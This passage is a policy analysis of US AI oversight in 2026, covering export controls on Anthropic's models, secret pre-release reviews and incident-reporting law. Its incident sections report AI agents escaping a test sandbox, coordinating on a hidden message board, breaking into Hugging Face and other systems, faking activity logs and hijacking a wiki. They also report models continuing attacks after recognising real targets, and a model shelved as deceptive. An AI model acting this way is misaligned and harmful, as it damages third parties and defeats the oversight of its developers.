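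Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds without action by Congress. The agency could use 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet placed elsewhere on the control list. Every developer would then know which models concerned the government. The dispute over whether remote use is an export would still apply to the new control.

The July bill on emergency shutdowns by the Department of Homeland Security would let officials take a model offline without having to present the shutdown as a restriction on foreigners.

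Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, according to Rozenshtein. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June Anthropic said such a power should have a basis in statute and be transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

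The table compares these proposals with the June letter, the graded responses that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed, and the European power already in force.

| Power or proposal | Who decides | Evidence or trigger | Notice, appeal and time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | Commerce Department | Its own finding of an "unacceptable risk" | No formal notice or hearing; very limited court review; no end date |
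| Published export control | BIS | Technical thresholds for all developers | Developers can read the thresholds in advance; court review stays limited |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS | Foreign remote access to an item under export controls | Leaves the main complaints about process unanswered |
| July shutdown bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | The limit to emergencies is the main check |
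| Amodei's proposal | The government; no particular agency | Third-party assessment showing unacceptable risks | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, with the details left open |
| CNAS framework | The government, after tests by CAISI and the NSA | A jailbreak that testers have reproduced and tried on other models | A response in proportion to the severity |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A serious and substantiated concern, for measures against systemic risk | Preliminary findings and a chance to respond before a fine; appeal to the EU's courts |

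The CNAS framework has the most useful test of evidence. In June the two sides argued over whether Amazon's technique gave users anything they could not get from other models. A rule requiring officials to try the technique on those models first would have addressed the question before the shutdown. Amodei's idea of a third-party assessment could do the same, if neither the developer nor the officials seeking the order could choose the assessor alone.

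### The risks of abuse and delay

Critics of the June order feared that officials would use such a power against companies they disliked. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told CyberScoop he was sceptical partly because of the administration's "announced antipathy" to Anthropic (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, CyberScoop, 2026). Representative Bennie Thompson complained in the same article that political appointees were making ad hoc decisions that belonged to experts. The fear of retaliation gained support in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled in the separate Pentagon dispute that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Her ruling did not concern the export order.

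R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has flaws and asks whether the government can now shut down an AI company's model whenever someone finds one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of government oversight, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" available. Someone can support a power to block models and still oppose one that officials can use without giving reasons.

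Other critics doubt that export controls are the right tool. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States cannot use them to stop frontier AI from spreading and should regulate it better at home. CEPA, a think tank, says the shutdown hurt the people defending computer networks while Chinese competitors gained ground. The Next Web reports that even the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them.

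The opposite objection is that a fair process would be too slow. Public comment on a new rule can take months. If criminals were using a universal jailbreak to attack hospitals, even a week's wait for an independent assessment could be too long. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the administration was right to treat AI hacking abilities as a national security issue, but he worried about harming American companies and their allies. The European procedure has a similar weakness because it relies on fines.

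An emergency power matters only when the developer refuses to act or disagrees about the danger, as Anthropic did on 12 June. A statute could let officials act immediately in such cases and require them to justify the order soon afterwards.

Italy's urgent order against ChatGPT was subject to a similar rule and needed ratification within 30 days. A 30-day limit would have made no difference to Anthropic, because the government cleared its models after 18 days. Under a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to present its evidence to a judge or an independent panel by 19 June or let the order expire.

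## June to December 2026: government requests before a release

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers before releasing them to the public. OpenAI agreed without receiving an export control letter, so nobody had to decide whether answering a prompt counts as an export. In September, officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until American agencies had reviewed them. They reportedly dropped the request within weeks.

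The White House says companies make their own release decisions. Critics say it now runs what amounts to a licensing system. The White House finished written rules for these reviews in August but has shown them only to selected companies.

### The request to OpenAI

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model while the administration was building its framework for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

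OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic shutdown and had let them preview the model's abilities. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman then told employees in a memo that the launch would be limited. He wrote that OpenAI had told the government that a limited launch was "not our preferred long term model", and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

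The same source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while generating about a third as much output. However, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules.

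In April, Anthropic had chosen, without being asked, to keep Mythos Preview from the public, so officials were asking OpenAI to do roughly the same with a comparable model. They may also have wanted to avoid an obvious inconsistency, since an unrestricted OpenAI launch on 26 June would have let the public use a model close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability while the Commerce Department was still restricting Fable 5.

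### A list of names and the government's feedback

OpenAI opened the preview on Friday 26 June. The chosen customers could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but ordinary ChatGPT users could not. These customers were around 20 organisations, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

OpenAI executives told reporters that day that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving the names. They planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. The process therefore did not exclude foreign customers in principle, although the Commerce Department had treated foreign access as the whole problem in Anthropic's case.

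Accounts differ on how much power the government's feedback carried. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only notified officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says officials approved access customer by customer. The executives' description fits these two reports better, since OpenAI would have little reason to wait for feedback on a list unless officials could object to a name. It is not publicly known whether officials rejected anyone.

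Altman announced the limited preview on Twitter as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company's announcement said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had accepted it as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

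That explanation implies OpenAI expected that refusing would delay the public launch further. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive argued with officials on the phone, and by that evening his company had to withdraw both its new models. OpenAI did not mention this, but probably took it into account.

### The public release and the disputed "green light"

During the preview, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests, and OpenAI stationed technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI announced late that night that the models would go public on Thursday 9 July, and it released all three that day, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The preview had lasted 13 days.

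A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything. The official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary, and pointed to Executive Order 14409.

The official's statement was right about the law, since nothing obliged OpenAI to wait, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed the plan because the government asked, and announced the public release only after more government testing. Officials had also spoken of approval. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although that model was under a licence requirement at the time.

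Both sides could be describing the same conversation. An official can tell a company that the government has no remaining concerns without formally approving the release, and a company that has been waiting for that message will treat it as permission.

### Who chooses the first customers

In April, Anthropic itself picked the first outside users of Mythos Preview. By early June, it was giving the administration a list of organisations to approve. On 26 June, Lutnick attached his own list to the letter allowing a partial release of Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI began its preview with customers whose names it had sent to the government.

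On 17 July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had taken new steps to decide which companies could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future rollouts. CNBC wrote that this left the future of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar cybersecurity programme, in doubt.

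The means was apparently "Gold Eagle", the clearinghouse that the June order had called for and the administration had launched that week. Its stated purpose was to help companies find and fix software flaws. An anonymous source told CNBC that it would also let the White House decide which companies could access new models. If so, it went well beyond the order, which gave the clearinghouse no such role and said developers and officials would choose trusted partners together.

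The White House gave CNBC much the same reply it had given Axios. An official said that the White House does not approve private companies' releases and that the companies decide on timing and scope. The official did not directly say who chooses the partners, though "scope" may have been meant to include that.

CNBC's strongest claims come from one or two unnamed people and are partly about arrangements that had not yet begun. The June lists are better evidence, because Lutnick's letter and OpenAI's executives confirm them. The lists show that officials already had a say in who could use two companies' models first, by law in one case and by request in the other.

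There is a reasonable security argument for giving officials a say in who gets early access. Intelligence agencies may know things about a customer that an AI company does not, and officials had already objected to a South Korean firm on Anthropic's list. But early access is commercially valuable, and officials could favour their friends. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which the administration treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but excludes its Democratic counterpart. Without published criteria, an outsider would have trouble telling a political choice from a security one.

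### The framework finished in August

OpenAI had justified the June preview partly as a stopgap until the government finished the framework that the order required by 1 August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the administration feedback on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained or who had seen it.

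The next day, staff from more than ten companies met ONCD at the White House to go through it. The companies included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the three leading developers, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document. Even the companies that have read the final text are therefore mostly relying on memory, sources told Axios in September.

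Reports differ slightly on how final that text was. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the companies had come to review the current draft, and 高 reported that they were still discussing whether to hold another meeting. Axios' September report, however, calls the version shown at the meeting the final copy.

Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended or were briefed on the meetings and spoke to Axios anonymously.

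| Subject | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open models | Excluded; the text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release |
| Review period | 30 days before release |
| Version to submit | Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to the public version as possible |
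| Security | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, and detailed logs of who uses a model |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the government, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | Unclear who they are, or whether any foreign government qualifies |
| Incidents | No process for companies to report incidents publicly |

One source told Axios that the government was in effect relying on developers to recognize when they had built a new frontier model. That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose flagship models clearly qualify, but it gives little guidance to a company whose model is nearly as capable, or one that has improved an old model without renaming it.

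The government's tests are more useful when it asks for a nearly finished version, because results for an early version can soon go out of date, as UK AISI's did for Mythos Preview. But if the tests find a problem, the developer has less time to fix it before the planned launch.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

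Competition with China is the most likely explanation for the exemption. American reviews do not bind Chinese developers, whose cheaper open models were catching up, so delaying American open models might mainly have helped their Chinese competitors. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote in response, "This is how you lose the AI race." Nvidia also took part in the August discussions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports open models and had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, but it is not known whether he influenced the exemption.

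### Why the text is private, and whom that helps

The administration told companies on 4 August that it would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It is not publicly known to have been released since then.

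The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August defended this only briefly, saying that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". One could add that publishing the cyber tests and the threshold for a covered model, both of which the order classifies, could show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials most. It could also help a developer build a model that scores just below the threshold. Details of how the government stores unreleased models could help thieves steal them.

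These reasons justify blacking out some passages, but not preventing companies from reading which office to contact, how long a review lasts or what happens if they disagree with the result. The order does not classify the framework, and Axios reported that policymakers had expected to see it.

Smaller developers have the most to lose from secrecy. Semafor reported that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these organisations thought secrecy entrenched the biggest developers, and that the White House had generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

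The objection has some merit, because three of the largest companies were able to suggest changes to rules that their future competitors cannot read. The effect is probably modest for now. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework, and open-source developers are exempt. The secrecy would most hurt a smaller company with a closed model that was about to catch up, because it would have to negotiate its first review without knowing what its competitors had agreed to.

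Others object on behalf of the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that helped lead the September letter, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight into a civilian-led federal system set up by law. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

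### Voluntary reviews or licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps taken since April together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Its evidence includes the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, the reported approval in July and the secret framework. It describes the controls on Anthropic as an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

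The think tank often opposes President Trump, but people with different politics have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later became a critic, said the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

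The most direct evidence comes from the government. Asked about compulsion in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reminded companies that it was available by saying that his agency had "tools at our disposal". He did not say that BIS would use those tools against anyone who declined a review.

The White House can fairly reply that nobody has shown that a company suffered for refusing an early review. Anthropic had shared its models before the June order, and officials acted against it over a reported jailbreak and a dispute about customers, not because it had refused testing. A better test would be a large developer turning down a request like the one about GPT-5.6 and launching its model anyway, which OpenAI did not do.

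The arrangement lacks protections that licensing laws usually include. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, receives a decision and can often appeal. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for the government in June, but it also had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to challenge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approval system was "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

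The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

The administration has so far preferred promises to legislation. In September, six companies signed a set of promises called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which deals more with how companies govern themselves than with who approves a release. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed along with the three leading developers. The accord covers audits, internal controls and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

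### American tests before British ones

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another official reason for putting American testers first: "Because they're American companies".

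The security reason is plausible. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, it makes sense for American defenders to start repairs before more people have the model, even in an allied government. But UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours, so developers would lose a tester with a record of finding weaknesses they had missed. Although the request formally only delayed British testing, UK AISI would have no time to test the model before its public release if the American review lasted until shortly before launch.

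The companies did not object, according to Politico, as cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kommersant adds that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. It is unclear whether the White House asked for both refusals, and Anthropic may have made the earlier decision by itself.

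On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the reversal also covers Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), so the public evidence for the reversal is mainly the Telegraph's report.

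Butcher calls the original request an order and a ban. Reuters calls it a request, which is more accurate because no report cites a legal power behind it. But Reuters also wrote that developers could now share models with Britain "without running afoul of" the administration, which suggests they had not felt free to do so before. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework left open.

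### The Astra models and Claude Fable 5.2

By 9 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. GPT-5.6 had stayed below that threshold, yet the government had asked OpenAI to limit its launch. Officials probably took at least as much interest in Astra, but no similar request is publicly known. The framework's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI submitted the model or how long any review lasted.

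The process seems to have been unsettled. Axios' sources said, in the same September report that mentioned Astra's release, that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models the framework covered. Any review of Astra probably depended on the working relationship OpenAI had built with officials over GPT-5.6.

The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in November. The companies' legal positions differed, however. The Commerce Department could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke the undertakings it gave in June, while OpenAI is not known to have signed anything with a comparable penalty. If Anthropic kept its separate promise of early access and Fable 5.2 qualified, officials had the model before the public did.

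Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

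In June the government asked for the delay because of what GPT-5.6 could help people do, whereas OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. Executive Order 14409 defines a covered model by its cyber abilities, so a government review limited to those abilities could pass a model that deceives its users, provided it was no better at hacking than models already on sale.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the test results as an incident either, because California's definition excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra internally, the state might still learn about such risks from OpenAI's regular risk summaries.

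## July to December 2026: what companies reported after incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Both companies told the public within a week. California officials said state law had not required OpenAI to report its case, and no federal law did.

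Officials therefore relied at first on what the companies chose to disclose. By October the EU's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed both.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and confined the agents to a "sandbox", an isolated environment without internet access. Some agents that could not solve their tasks found a way out of the sandbox, shared what they learned through an improvised message board, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its technical report.

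Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment.

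OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in their research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

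It is less clear when OpenAI told the authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it gives no dates and names no agencies. In OpenAI's technical report, the chapter on the company's response describes work with lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the affected businesses, but does not mention any authorities.

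OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company should have responded sooner to some early signals.

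These dates matter because reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI could have reported in May or early July, before the Hugging Face break-in, that its agents were escaping their restrictions. The people who saw the first signs and the people who handled the July outage understood the situation differently. OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

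OpenAI also informed the public in stages. Its first notice covered Hugging Face. On 28 July the company added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. It described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published the full technical report on 26 August.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

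OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found signs of internet access that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments, had left a connection open. The models attacked real organisations that they took to be part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security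 company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
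| Break-in | 11–13 July | April at the earliest |
| Discovery | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 24 July, on the second day of a review |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July |
| Notice to an authority | Law enforcement and the EU AI Office; dates unclear | None named in Anthropic's account |
| Notice to the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Anthropic argued that its case was milder because its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and because it had found the incidents itself. Both points are fair, but it looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement, about three months after the earliest one. The delay also affected the victims, since an organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot warn its customers or meet its duties under privacy law.

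The July count was also incomplete. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, had missed the case. The company disclosed it on 9 September and said a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no others. A law requiring companies to report incidents they discover would not have produced a report on the January break-in for months, because Anthropic did not know about it.

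On 30 June, Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to address security risks in Mythos 5 and to inform the government of "any malicious activity". The wording seems aimed at users, but it could also cover a break-in by the model. Anthropic's July account of the Mythos 5 incident does not mention telling the department, and the department is not known to have threatened to restore the licence requirement in response.

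### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

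This is plainly right for three of the law's four categories, which require death, injury or catastrophic harm, because the agents caused none. It is less clear for the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The law's exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. For an incident to fall in this category, the developer must also conclude that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued in July that it did not, but that became harder to defend after 26 August, when the company called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. In his reported remark,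 Snow did not explain how his office treated this category.

The argument for a duty to report is weaker in Anthropic's cases. Its models broke into real systems, but Anthropic does not say they deceived the company to escape its monitoring.

Neither company is publicly known to have filed a report with the state. Outsiders could not find out through a records request, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. A company could also have reported voluntarily. According to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. A filing about OpenAI's research model would therefore at least have told officials that the public could not use it.

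The state may have learned more from the regular summaries of risk from internal use, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes, but these are confidential too. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's summer summary described the escaped agents or whether its spring summary mentioned the activity its staff had seen in May.

Some lawmakers were dissatisfied with this arrangement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

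OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the incident it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom's September order on new safety rules revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation into the hack. He can bring a case even if no incident report was missed, because a large developer can also violate SB 53 by breaking its own published safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made that kind of complaint about OpenAI's Astra models in September. It argued that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with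 latest model releases*). Outsiders can check such a complaint, unlike a confidential filing, by comparing what the company promised with what it published.

### What the EU AI Office received

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. If the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July to report and Anthropic until about 29 July. There is no public record of whether they met those deadlines.

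The models involved also matter, because the act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents involved models that it had already released when it discovered the incidents. The third involved only an unreleased model, so Anthropic could most easily argue that it had no duty to report that one.

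A second OpenAI case became public through the press on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in May and used it to exchange messages. On 7 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was monitoring the situation closely and had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

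Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that timing is the central issue, since the act requires a report "without undue delay". A report sent in June would suggest that the system had worked, while one sent after Reuters began asking questions would suggest that OpenAI had waited until the incident was about to become public. Whether the report was late also depends on when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

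In another case, OpenAI filed no formal report of a security incident called "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv's headline presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article is more cautious and notes that the act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have thought that informal contact was enough, or that the incident did not qualify.

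Regnier, speaking for the Commission, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Completed reports remain confidential, so outsiders cannot compare what OpenAI told the Commission with what it later told the public.

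By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

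Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about its scope. The companies could argue that the act does not apply, but refusing to answer would be risky. If the AI Office used its formal powers under Article 91, an incomplete or misleading answer could lead to a fine even if the incident turned out not to be reportable.

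### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack as it happened. They set no deadline and did not threaten a subpoena. Mission Local later reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

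In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

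The FTC was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not have to show that anything met the definition of an AI incident. It could ask, for instance, whether a company had called its safeguards reliable while its own staff were recording failures. Internal records are especially useful for this. An incident report contains the company's summary of an event, but the FTC can subpoena the messages employees wrote at the time, such as those behind the decision on 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue.

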